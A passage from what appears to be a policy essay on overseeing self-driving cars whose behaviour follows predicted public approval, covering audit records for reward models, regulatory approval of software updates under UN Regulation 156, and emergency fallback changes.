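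A car whose driving network was trained against a reward model has no f to record, so the company would have to archive the reward model, its training data and each version of the network instead. An investigator could then calculate how the reward model rates the pass, but could not establish that the rating caused it. This is a good reason to prefer an onboard predictor wherever predicted approval may affect someone's safety.

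### Who approves an update

A new model and a change in public opinion can alter the car's behaviour in the same way, but they raise different questions. If the developer replaces the model and keeps the same survey, engineers can check whether the new model predicts the survey answers better. If opinion changes, the update may be wrong even if the new predictions are accurate. For example, if a bitter dispute about cycle lanes raised a city's average approval of close passes, an automatic update would make cars pass closer to cyclists because drivers had become angrier with them.

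The manufacturer should never let new survey results automatically change how its cars drive. Legislators or regulators should first set limits that survey results cannot change, including minimum distances and the ban on weighing personal characteristics. Within those limits, the manufacturer can propose an update, but someone who does not profit from the update should approve any change that shifts risk from one group of road users to another.

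Regulators could review changes in the car's behaviour through the existing process for software updates. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage updates through an audited system and to involve the approval authority when an update affects something it approved. The authority could make the car's behaviour on a fixed set of scenes part of the approval. Suppose an update changes the chosen manoeuvre in 40 of 10,000 scenes. The manufacturer could itself approve the 34 changes that affect only comfort or courtesy, and publish a summary of them. The authority would examine the other six, which give a cyclist less room, and consult cyclists' and pedestrians' groups before deciding.

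The manufacturer should also report separately to the authority on the possible effects of new answers from the public, a new model, and a new λ or threshold. Rerunning the scenes with one change at a time would show which changes mattered. Without that breakdown, a company could raise λ for commercial reasons and present the result as a response to public opinion.

Some updates cannot wait for a review. If the company finds that its predictor overrates passes on bends, it should be free to switch the predictor off there immediately and report the change afterwards. The fallback needs prior approval, because braking more often carries its own risks. The directive adds a financial incentive to act quickly, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update that safety requires, as well as for a defect that an update introduces.
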